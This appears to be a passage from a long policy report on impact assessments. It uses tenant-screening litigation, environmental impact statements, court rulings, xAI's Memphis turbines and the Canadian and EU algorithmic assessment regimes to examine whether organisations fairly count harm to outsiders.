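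Only one of the two SafeRent plaintiffs was able to appeal. Louis offered references from a landlord and an employer, but Metropolitan, the company managing the flats, replied that it took no appeals and could not override the screening result. A different housing provider rejected Douglas, who appealed with the help of a housing advocacy group and got the flat. A screening company that counts appeals as a safeguard is relying on landlords whose policies it may not control, and on applicants finding help in time.

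### What the templates settle

A good form can prevent some of these failures. Microsoft's public Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template (Microsoft, 2022) has a table with a row for each stakeholder and columns for benefits and harms. It asks who will use the system's output to make decisions and whom those decisions will be about. It also asks how false positives and false negatives would affect stakeholders, so a team assessing tenant-screening software would have to write about the 1,000 applicants as well as the 200 landlords. The accompanying guide (Microsoft, 2022) prompts teams to consider people whom the system evaluates "whether or not by choice", passers-by, and communities that long-term use may affect.

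The template also requires teams to look beyond averages. If a system affects who gets housing, the team must state which demographic groups it is prioritising and how the system might affect each one. Microsoft lists housing among the sensitive uses that teams must report to its Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft's template has no scale for severity or likelihood, unlike Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms. So a team can't score the harm to a rejected applicant by what the rejection costs Microsoft, but it also has no rule for deciding which of twenty listed harms to tackle first. Microsoft's *Harms Modeling*, a separate exercise, offers a qualitative way to think about how large a harm might be. The template sets no period over which to count harm, although it requires a review at least once a year. It also covers one system at a time, with a question about how the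 system relates to other products but none about what their combined effect on an applicant would be.

Microsoft's assessment can give credit for safeguards that don't exist yet. The summary table asks for "initial ideas for mitigations", which is reasonable because Microsoft requires the assessment early in development, typically while a team is still defining the product. But the guide's worked example, an invented system for allocating hospital beds, says that a harm to poorer patients "is mitigated by" evaluating the data and modifying the system, although no one has yet done either. The guide then tells the team to discuss the harms that remain unmitigated, so a harm could be left out of that discussion because a safeguard is planned. However, once one of Microsoft's goals applies to a system, the team must complete the associated requirements during development.

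The imaginary hospital team also leaves past patients off its list. It used their anonymised records to train the system, but reasons that the system can't affect them once it is running. That is probably right about bed allocation, but it assumes that nobody will ever re-identify the records. The team has therefore counted anonymisation as an effective safeguard before listing the harm it is meant to prevent.

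ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on impact assessments for AI systems published in May 2025, now covers much of the same ground (ISO/IEC, 2025). It has separate clauses on directly affected parties, other interested parties, foreseeable misuse, impact scales and approval. An organisation that follows it should therefore at least identify the applicants as affected. But the standard is guidance, and the organisation has to set its own scales and thresholds. According to the introduction, organisations are also expected to feed what they learn about effects on people into their overall risk assessment. If the screening company did that and its overall assessment measured severity by loss to the company, the 20 would become a 5 again.

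Because so much is left to the team, its priorities matter. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners found it hard to decide which stakeholders and demographic groups to focus on, and often had little contact with the people concerned. Business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups, which in tenant screening would mean putting landlords ahead of voucher holders. The study was small, focused on fairness, and predates the current generation of AI products, so practice may have changed.

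More recent work covers assessment methods more than the people using them. Researchers had proposed 38 methods of AI impact assessment by 2021, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024). Some aim to make companies address the social consequences of their systems, while others check a system against the organisation's own principles. Vei and colleagues argue that most frameworks focus on the organisation's own compliance and liability and overlook the people who suffer the harm. That criticism doesn't fit Microsoft's template well, because many of its questions are about those people. The criticism fits the later steps better, where someone has to decide how much each harm matters.

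### Who may accept the risk

At the end of an assessment, someone has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. At the screening company, this may be the product manager, who wants to launch, and the people bearing the risk have no part in the decision. In its sign-off box, Microsoft asks each reviewer to confirm that the document benefited from collaboration and a range of expertise within the team, but not that the remaining harm is acceptable. A housing product would get a further review from the Office of Responsible AI, which is somewhat independent of the product team but still part of Microsoft.

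It is even less clear who accepts the risk when one company builds a system and another uses it. Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent's lawyers argued the company should not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. But Metropolitan had written to Louis that the third-party screening service had denied her tenancy. According to the *Amended Complaint*, landlords chose the minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores, and could not change the algorithm. Each company could write a risk assessment that attributes the rejection to the other.

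Judge Kelley let the federal fair-housing claims against both companies proceed but dismissed a claim under Massachusetts consumer-protection law. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million, denying any wrongdoing. Of that, $1.175 million went into a fund for rejected applicants and administrative costs, and up to $1.1 million was for the applicants' lawyers. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) limits the settlement to voucher holders who missed out on housing in Massachusetts because of their score, so applicants without vouchers or in other states get nothing from it, even if their scores were wrong.

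The changes to SafeRent's practices may matter more than the money. For five years, landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024). An independent third party agreed to by the plaintiffs must validate any new score, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein (2024). This gives outsiders a say in the assessment itself, which neither Microsoft's sign-off nor the company's matrix did.

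In a similar dispute, the rental platform Tenant Turner settled a complaint about its treatment of voucher holders in July 2026 (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement*, 2026). But six days before Kelley's ruling, another federal judge had found for SafeRent on fair-housing claims after a trial, in a case brought against the company under its former name (Bryant, *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, 2023). She awarded one plaintiff, a severely disabled man, $4,000 in damages plus legal fees on a separate credit-reporting claim. Judging by that outcome, an assessor who had given the harm a 1 for severity to the company would have been about right.

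## What does the record of environmental impact assessment show?

The tenant-screening example shows how an assessment can leave out harm to outsiders, but the company is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. Environmental impact assessment, a much older practice, provides better evidence. The United States introduced it in 1970, and most other countries have since adopted it. Before a large mine, dam or oil well can go ahead, somebody has to report on its likely effects, and a public authority has to consider the report when deciding whether to allow the project.

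The people who write an environmental impact assessment usually work for the project's proponent, the company or public body that wants to build it. Ensia (2018) describes measuring a project's impact on nature as a legal duty of the company behind it. In the United States, federal agencies are responsible for the reports, but the Interior Department's rules now allow permit applicants to write them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). Environmental assessment is therefore largely self-assessment, though with more supervision than most. It should be more likely than other self-assessments to count harm to outsiders fairly, because the law requires it, the public can often read the result, and its purpose is to assess harm to the surroundings.

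### What 68 statements contained

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Most dated from 2012 to 2015, and the researchers generally took the ten most recent from each place. They counted the impacts that each statement's writers had called potential, residual or significant (roughly, serious enough to matter for the decision), and did not judge the projects themselves.

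The median statement reported two significant impacts from the project itself. It reported no significant cumulative impacts, meaning the combined effects of the project and others around it. None of the seven jurisdictions differed detectably from these medians, even though they were assessing very different mixes of projects. (With about ten statements each, only a large difference would have shown up.)

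The counts of significant impacts were low largely because assessors took safeguards into account. In 19% of the statements, or about 13, assessors had judged significance both before and after doing so. Those statements contained 447 impacts that had a safeguard attached and were judged significant without it. With the safeguards included, assessors reclassified 425 of these as not significant, leaving 22. If the safeguards had worked for only four in five of the 447, about 89 significant impacts would have remained, four times as many as the assessors reported.

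Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how effective the safeguards would be and how uncertain that was, though the safeguards may have been as good as the statements implied. The assessors also didn't discuss research suggesting that some common measures, such as creating new fish habitat to replace what a project destroys, may not work. They hedged some promises with phrases like "where feasible", so a reader couldn't tell whether anyone would carry them out. The median share of promises hedged this way was between 5% and 11%. However, authorities often demand more detail as a condition of the permit, after the statement is finished.

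The assessments most clearly undercounted harms that occur long after a project ends. Nine of the statements were for mines at risk of acid drainage, which occurs when water and air react with exposed rock and the acid runs off into streams. Field studies have found it decades and even centuries after a mine closed, and modern treatment doesn't reliably prevent it. Yet most of the nine assessments covered no more than four years after closure, and only one, for a mine in British Columbia, covered as long a period as the research would justify. The owners of all nine mines planned to take measures against acid drainage and monitor the water, so they knew about the problem, but most of the assessments ended too early to count harm to people who will depend on those streams in fifty years.

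Cumulative impacts got little attention. In total, 28% of the statements reported cumulative impacts without explaining how they had been assessed, and another 53% described a method without mentioning how impacts might interact. A further 15% acknowledged that impacts might add up. Only 4% acknowledged that one impact might worsen or partly cancel another, which research suggests is common. No statement included extra safeguards against cumulative impacts. Singh and colleagues offer the innocent explanation that a company can only take measures on land it controls.

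### Whom the assessors asked

Assessors consulted business groups for 88% of the statements and political groups for 97%. They consulted environmental groups for 70%, Indigenous groups for 58% (leaving out England and Wales) and community organisations for only 51%. Singh and colleagues can't say why. Some community groups may have had nothing at stake or no staff to send, and others may never have been invited. However, in Canada and New Zealand, where the law strongly requires consultation with Indigenous peoples, assessors consulted Indigenous groups for 100% of the statements. The legal requirement seems a more likely explanation for this than Indigenous groups in those two countries having more time to take part.

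Assessors usually consulted local people by writing down their concerns or answering them at a meeting, and then decided themselves how significant the impacts were. The exceptions were five New Zealand statements for which Māori teams identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts on them. Everywhere, assessors relied mainly on professional judgement to decide significance, and in 69% of the statements they did not clearly describe their criteria. The auditors were also using professional judgement when they judged the same accounts differently depending on who had hired them.

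None of this evidence directly compares outsiders' losses with the proponent's own. Environmental statements aren't meant to estimate the proponent's losses, such as a mining company's legal bills, so Singh and colleagues couldn't compare the two. Their findings bear on whether assessors count harm to the surroundings properly, and only indirectly on whether the same people would have been more careful about risks to their employer's money.

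### Harmless projects or lenient assessors?

The count of two significant impacts per project might be correct. A company that knows it will have to publish an assessment has good reason to move a road away from a wetland before the assessment is written, and to drop projects that could never pass. The statements would then describe only the projects that remained, and low counts would be a sign that the law was working. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. They also raise the possibility that the methods are biased.

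Early redesign could explain why a statement lists few serious impacts in the first place, but not how 447 serious impacts became 22, because those 447 remained after any redesign. That drop is justified only if the safeguards work. Redesign doesn't explain the mining statements either. A well-designed mine may never leak, but showing this requires looking further ahead than four years.

Approval rates are weak evidence of whether the system works. When the researchers collected their data, authorities had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4% and not yet decided on the rest, so about 95% of decisions were approvals. That could be because bad projects never got as far as a decision, or because authorities approve whatever they receive.

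Separating the two readings requires comparing what assessors predicted with what happened after construction. Honest assessors will make many mistakes, but they should overestimate impacts about as often, and by about as much, as they underestimate them. In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley compared numerical predictions in Australian impact statements with later monitoring. The predictions were 44% accurate on average, where 100% would be a perfect match. Average accuracy was 33% when the impact was worse than predicted and 53% when it was as predicted or milder. This suggests that assessors missed by more when they were too optimistic, although the second group includes any exact predictions, which raises its average. The audit is also old, and it covers only predictions that were precise enough to check and were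 later monitored.

Approved projects can turn out worse than predicted even if no assessor was biased. An authority that approves only the projects with the least predicted harm will tend to pick those whose assessors happened to be too optimistic. This effect can't account for much where authorities approve nearly everything, as they did in Singh's sample, but it could matter a good deal where approval is stricter.

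Another approach is to change who pays the assessor and see whether the findings change. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, did roughly this, and the findings did change. Much of the published criticism of environmental statements themselves is less systematic. Laurance (2022), in *Why environmental impact assessments often fail*, writes that a surprisingly large number contain major inaccuracies, especially in developing countries. This is a serious charge from an experienced ecologist, but it is not a measured rate.

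On balance, there is good evidence that assessors use lenient methods. They credit safeguards without testing them and stop counting harms too early. It is less clear how much harm this hides, because nobody can tell from the statements alone whether correcting these methods would slightly or greatly increase the number of impacts rated significant.

### Where the law draws the line

Sometimes an assessor leaves out a harm because the law allows it. The highest courts in Britain and the United States have each recently ruled, in a case about a project involving oil, on how far from a project an assessor has to look for harms.

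The UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) concerned a plan to pump oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. The company argued that its climate assessment needed to cover only greenhouse gases released within the well site's boundary, and could leave out emissions from burning the oil elsewhere. The council accepted this and granted permission. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision in court.

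Finch lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, then won in the Supreme Court by three votes to two. Both sides agreed that the oil would inevitably be burnt and that a standard method existed for estimating the emissions. The majority concluded that these emissions were effects of the project and that the law set no geographical limit on the effects an assessment must cover. They distinguished oil from steel, which can end up in so many different products that an estimate might be guesswork. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national governments should deal with such emissions through policy and that a local planning authority was not an appropriate body to decide the question.

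The ruling required the council to count the emissions before deciding on the wells, but still allowed it to approve them. The council could therefore no longer leave the emissions out of its assessment, though it might still disregard them when making its decision.

A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the US Supreme Court considered a planned railway of about 85 miles to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved it without examining in detail the extra drilling and refining it would lead to. An appeals court objected, partly because Gulf Coast communities near the refineries already suffered heavy pollution. As the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains, the Supreme Court sided with the board, ruling that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project under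 review and leave out separate projects, even if it can foresee them and they would not happen otherwise.

All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but three gave a narrower reason. Railways have to carry any lawful freight, so the board could not have turned this railway down because of the oil. In their view, an agency doesn't need to study an effect it has no power to act on.

The two cases reached different outcomes partly because their facts differed. Horse Hill's assessors left out what would happen to the oil the site itself produced, while the railway would carry oil that other companies had yet to drill. The courts differed more sharply over who decides which effects an assessment must cover. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that, on facts as clear as those at Horse Hill, different councils could reasonably reach opposite answers. The US Supreme Court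 majority told judges to defer to any limit that an agency could reasonably defend. One US agency may therefore count the harm to people living near a refinery in Texas or Louisiana while another leaves it out, without either breaking the law.

British judges relied on *Finch* to overturn permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven in September 2024 and to rule in January 2025 that the approvals of two offshore fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, were unlawful. In the United States, the government withdrew its common rules for environmental reviews in April 2025, before the *Seven County* ruling, which left more to each agency. By March 2026, Bloomberg Government had found only three cases since that ruling in which lower courts threw out an agency's action. Two of them involved logging projects near grizzly bear habitat, where the Forest Service had declared the effects insignificant without saying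 exactly where the roads would go. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to write the Supreme Court's deference to agencies into law, but the Senate had not.

### xAI's turbines

The AI industry now has environmental disputes of its own, because data centres need a great deal of electricity. In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee. xAI soon began installing gas turbines to power it. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, neighbours noticed the turbines first, and when the centre asked the county health department for the permits that August, the department had none. (The centre represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against xAI, so its account is that of one side.)

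xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. Local officials said that an exemption let the company run them for up to 364 days without a permit, Fortune (2025) reported, while a lawyer for the centre said that no such exemption existed for turbines. Some of the officials involved had signed nondisclosure agreements, a state representative told Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*. A Chamber of Commerce official defended the secrecy, calling confidentiality "a hallmark of economic development".

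The health department issued the permit in July 2025. According to the Tri-State Defender, the department said that xAI had met every legal requirement, including modelling of how the pollution would disperse, and that the turbines would have equipment to cut nitrogen oxides. The model may well have been sound, but it covered 15 turbines with pollution controls, while the neighbours had been living for months near as many as 35 without them (Wittenberg, 2025, *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*). The official assessment of their exposure arrived about a year after the exposure began.

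Much the same happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI set up another plant to power its second data centre.

| | South Memphis | Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| xAI installs turbines without a permit | From June 2024 | August to December 2025 |
| xAI applies for a permit | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Public hearing | April 2025 | February 2026 |
| Regulator grants the permit | July 2025 | March 2026 |
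| Turbines reported on site before the permit | Up to 35 | Up to 27 |
| Turbines covered by the permit | 15 | 41 |

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. But in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated its longstanding policy that such machines need permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The state then approved 41 permanent turbines. A state official said that modelling showed emissions within federal and state limits, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Opponents have appealed, arguing that the data understated pollution from both the plant and nearby industry.

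The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that the Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise but said the court did not have to agree. The lawsuit seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. If courts regularly imposed penalties on that scale, a company would have a strong reason to finish its assessment before starting operations.

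Self-assessment is only partly to blame for this, since two regulators told xAI or the public that no permit was necessary. Even a compulsory assessment gives no protection while officials agree that it isn't due yet. An air permit also covers less than a full environmental assessment. In November 2025, neighbours in Southaven were complaining about noise, which a model of nitrogen oxides doesn't cover.

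### How far the comparison with AI goes

Environmental assessment suits turbines because they stay in one place, near people who can hear and photograph them. It is less suited to the AI system running inside the data centre. If that system is a voice-cloning service, assessors cannot use a map to find and notify the people it might harm, because fraudsters can use it against anyone they can reach by telephone. Victims may also never find out which company's software copied the voice.

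Another difference is that in many places a company can release an AI system without a permit, so no authority will send a thin assessment back for more work. This removes a check on low risk scores, but it also removes one reason for giving them, since a company gains less from a flattering assessment that nobody outside will act on. The company might therefore be franker about the risks, or it might not write an assessment at all.

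People assessing AI also have less evidence to work from. Geologists have watched old mines leak for generations, so the mining companies could have looked up how long acid drainage lasts. There is no comparable record of how a chatbot affects the people around its users over twenty years. But a company can change or withdraw an online system within hours of discovering a problem, whereas no one can restore a mined mountain. Early mistakes with AI therefore do less damage, provided someone is looking for the harm and the company hasn't already published the model for anyone to download.

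The weaknesses in method that Singh and colleagues found can also occur in assessments of products with no physical site, such as AI systems. An assessment can rate a serious harm as minor by assuming that an untested content filter will work, just as it can with an untested treatment pond. An AI company can stop counting harms a year after launch, as a mining company can stop four years after closure. Cumulative harm may be even harder to catch with AI. A health department can at least add up the emissions from a dozen polluters in its district, but when five landlords turn down the same applicant because of the same faulty score, there may be no office with a record of all five rejections.

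## How do algorithmic impact assessments treat people outside the organisation?

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, proposed that public agencies assess the effects of the algorithms they use. Its report *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, borrowed from environmental, privacy and human rights assessment. Before acquiring a system that makes or supports decisions about people, an agency would tell the public about it, assess how it might affect the communities concerned, and invite comments. Outside researchers could study its effects over time. Anyone affected could challenge an inadequate assessment, or a harmful use the agency had failed to correct.

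The agency's self-assessment was one part of this plan, and the other parts were meant to let outsiders check it. Canada and the European Union have since made self-assessment compulsory for many systems, but have adopted much less of the rest.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government introduced its rules in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* normally makes the assistant deputy minister whose programme will use a system responsible for completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and releasing the results before the system goes live. That official may also be relying on the system to clear a backlog. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. A team completes it at the start of the design phase, then again before launch to check that its answers match what it built. The team must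 consult the department's lawyers, but it answers the questions itself.

There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Most of the questions about affected people are in the impact area. They cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A team also has to consider how well the system works for people with different backgrounds and needs. These questions are about what a decision does to the person subject to it, whereas the invented tenant-screening company scored only its own potential losses.

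The impact area carries less than a third of the points, however, slightly fewer than the data area. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. A team that gave the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions and scored nothing elsewhere would get 31%, which would put the system at Level II, "moderate impact". In practice, such a system would pick up points in other areas too.

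Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, concern safeguards. If a team earns at least 80% of these points, its risk score is cut by 15%; otherwise the score doesn't change. Suppose a federal department bought the tenant-screening software to allocate subsidised flats, and its risk score came to 90 points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 61 safeguard points it would stay at Level III, but with 62 its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. At Level III a person has to make the final decision on each applicant, while at Level II the software may decide alone, so one extra point for better record-keeping could remove the requirement for a human decision.

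Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 safeguard points. A Canadian department could consult nobody and still get the reduction by collecting 62 of the other 67 points. But the reduction is capped at 15% of the department's score. In the 68 environmental statements, by contrast, assessors used safeguards to reclassify 95% of the serious impacts that had a safeguard attached.

Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know an answer should also choose "the lowest score option". This is sensible for safeguards, because a team gets no points for a safeguard it doesn't know about. But it gives departments a reason not to check for risks, because one that has never checked how its software treats disabled applicants gets a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

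### What departments have published

Canada requires departments to publish the final results, which is unusually open. In principle, anyone can compare the scores with what happened later, but nobody seems to have done so systematically. Departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

One algorithmic impact assessment covers a machine-learning model that helps organise work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. Thirty points would be about 18% on the present scale, and the model was at Level I. At that level, a department doesn't have to get a peer review, analyse how the system affects different groups, or notify claimants about it.

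The low score may well be right, because staff still review disputed issues. But one of the listed protections is that officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about the file, and claimants who have never heard of the model may not know there is anything to ask about.

The other example involves a more obviously sensitive technology, the facial recognition that the passport programme uses to confirm identities and detect fraud. The immigration department released an assessment of it in August 2025. The entry on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists "Peer Review" and "Gender-based Analysis Plus" among its keywords, so the department seems to have dealt with both. Passport applicants are outsiders who can't get a Canadian passport from anyone else. If the software mistakes an applicant for a fraudster, the applicant has to rely on officials to notice.

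Researchers have looked more closely at a related document, the federal AI Register, which the government first released in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The register is more recent, includes systems still in development, and covers office tools that make no decisions about anyone, so the gap between 409 and 22 doesn't show that departments skipped hundreds of assessments.

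Das and colleagues found that departments deploy 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency. Internal systems can still affect the public, for example when an official uses one to process a benefit claim. The fields that the researchers list for each entry include the system's users, developer, data sources and results, but not the people it might harm. They also found little about the training, discretion and uncertainty involved in running the systems. They conclude that the register presents AI as reliable tooling rather than as decisions people could contest. Their study is about how the government describes its systems, so it can't show whether departments scored the harms correctly.

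### Europe's two duties

EU law has two assessments that are explicitly about risk to people rather than to the organisation. One is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the other is in Article 27 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organisation in charge of processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score creditworthiness, and life and health insurers, when they deploy certain high-risk AI systems |
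| Whose harm it covers | People whose data the organisation processes | People and groups likely to be affected |
| Who sees it | The data protection authority, on request or if high risk remains | The market surveillance authority |
| What reaches the public | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to publish | A summary if the deployer is a public body, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control |
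| Applies from | May 2018 | December 2027 |

A data protection impact assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. Organisations must seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", which gives them wide discretion to skip this step.

The GDPR's wording also limits which outsiders an assessment has to cover. An organisation must carry out the assessment if its processing is likely to create a high risk for "natural persons", meaning anybody. But it then only has to assess the risks to "data subjects", the people whose data it holds. If the voice-cloning company processes a recording of the grandson, he is a data subject, but the grandmother who loses her savings to the fraudster is not, because the company has no data about her. A careful assessor would include her anyway, but one who followed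 the list of required contents could leave her out.

If an assessment shows that a high risk will remain after safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before starting. This lets the authority intervene, but it also gives the organisation a reason to decide that its safeguards will work. If it concludes that the remaining risk is low, the authority may never see the assessment.

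Because most data protection assessments stay private, there is little systematic evidence on how good they are, but courts occasionally review one. South Wales Police used live facial recognition on crowds in Cardiff, and a passer-by, Ed Bridges, sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the force's assessment, written under the equivalent British rules for police, was deficient. The police had assumed that their use of the cameras did not breach the right to private life, so they had not properly assessed the risk to the people they scanned. A lower court had found the same assessment adequate a year earlier. The case shows that an assessor can list all the passers-by and still underestimate the effect on them. It is no guide to the average assessment, because litigants choose weak ones to challenge.

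Article 27 goes further by requiring the deployer, before using a system, to identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer. The deployer must also explain what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. Article 27 generally doesn't apply to voice cloning, though if it did, the assessment would have to cover the defrauded grandmother. Apart from critical infrastructure, it covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and public benefits. Most private companies are exempt even for those uses. As a private provider of a public service, a housing association would probably have to assess tenant-screening software, but an ordinary landlord would have to only if the software counted as a test of creditworthiness.

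Nor does Article 27 require the deployer to consult the people it identifies, or forbid it to go ahead if the results are bad. The deployer must send the results to the authority, so it can't easily omit a harm without leaving a trace, but it can record a harm accurately and then disregard it. (Very large online platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act.)

Nobody has yet had to complete one of these assessments. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessments remain despite pressure to weaken or abolish them. But deployers may cross-refer to a data protection assessment,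 and EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut that treats fundamental rights as only a matter of data protection. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* also says the amendment gives deployers "greater allowances" under Article 27.

EDRi's worry is reasonable, because privacy is only one of the things at stake. Software could handle an applicant's data perfectly and still wrongly deny her a flat. Cross-referring to avoid describing the same database twice is harmless, but it does damage if the deployer treats the people in the database as the only people affected.

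### Fifteen Dutch trials

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest thing to evidence on completed fundamental rights assessments. It reports on 15 Dutch pilots of a tool that Utrecht University developed for the government in 2021. Staff from the university and a government technology team guided organisations through the tool during 2023. The standard format was five hours of discussion among lawyers, developers, privacy officers and managers, usually spread over two or three days.

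Straatman and colleagues report that participants liked the exercise and that those who had been sceptical were always pleasantly surprised. Many valued hearing how people in other roles had made their decisions. One participant said that problems had come up that the organisation needed to act on, even beyond the project under discussion. In some cases no fundamental right was at stake, but the group found ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible.

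Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this picture may be too favourable, because all the organisations volunteered and chose their own cases, which made a very risky or controversial algorithm less likely to come up. The organisers originally wanted only municipalities, but too few applied, and they struggled to fill the places even after inviting other public bodies.

The assessments also came late for preventing harm, because almost all the participants tested an algorithm that was already built or in use. By then it is too late to decide not to build it, and a team that has spent a year on a system is unlikely to conclude that it was a mistake. Canada's rule that a team must assess a system at the start of the design phase is better in this respect, though the assessor has less information at that point. One outside developer in the Dutch trials commented that many issues may still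 be too unclear at an early stage to answer properly.

The people subject to the algorithms took little part. Some organisations questioned whether a citizens' panel, as suggested in the tool, would add anything. The report lists about 50 roles that attended the sessions, and only one is "citizen". The list leaves out duplicates, so citizens may have attended more than once, but the other roles are mostly officials and suppliers.

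The pilots don't show whether the organisations gave proper weight to outsiders' losses. The university's staff were there to collect feedback on the process, so in principle they had no access to the completed documents. An organisation might also have had an excellent discussion but written down little of it.

### Do the measures fit the harm?

Some critics think the problems begin before anyone fills in a form, when people decide what will count as an impact. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which an assessment records. To construct an impact, somebody has to decide which aspects of a harm to measure, how to measure them, and who can demand a change if the result is bad. Metcalf and colleagues compared how this happened in older fields of impact assessment with proposals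 for algorithms. They warn that organisations may end up with metrics that make sense internally but are too far from what people experience.

Suppose the tenant-screening company promises that its rates of wrongful flags for voucher holders and other applicants will differ by no more than half a percentage point. The company can measure this gap and report next year that it has met the target. The measure counts a woman who spent four months in a hostel after a wrongful rejection as one case among hundreds. The company could also meet the target by wrongly flagging more people without vouchers, which would make nobody better off.

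Every assessment needs measures, so it isn't enough to point out that they are constructed. The Memphis health department regulated xAI's turbines partly by their nitrogen oxide emissions, a useful measure because doctors know a lot about what nitrogen oxides do to lungs. Error rates can be just as useful if someone has found out what happens to people after an error. Metcalf and colleagues want measures that stay as close as possible to the harms, and they argue that this takes several kinds of expertise and the involvement of the communities affected. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a longer report from the same research programme, similarly warns against falling back on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics.

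Canada's questionnaire gives the critique some support. It covers harm to health and livelihoods, but it turns these harms into points that a team adds to points for the data's security classification, so a good score in one area can make up for a bad one in another. The total is convenient for deciding which rules apply, but it is a poor measure of what any applicant stands to lose. However, the critique was mostly a warning about what could happen, based on history and on proposals, and no study has yet measured how far completed assessments differ from the harms that followed.

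It is easier to recommend involving the people affected than to do it. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page article revealed the pilot while the assessment was under way. They ask who pays for such work, and how an organisation that already plans to deploy a system responds to the evidence. Residents can help identify a harm and still have no say in whether the city goes ahead.

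### Firms' knowledge and firms' habits

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that a regulator can't assess a system it doesn't understand, and that the firm that built it has most of the relevant knowledge. The firm knows which designs it rejected, what its tests found and where the data came from. Any law that requires impact assessments therefore has to leave firms some discretion and depends on their cooperation.

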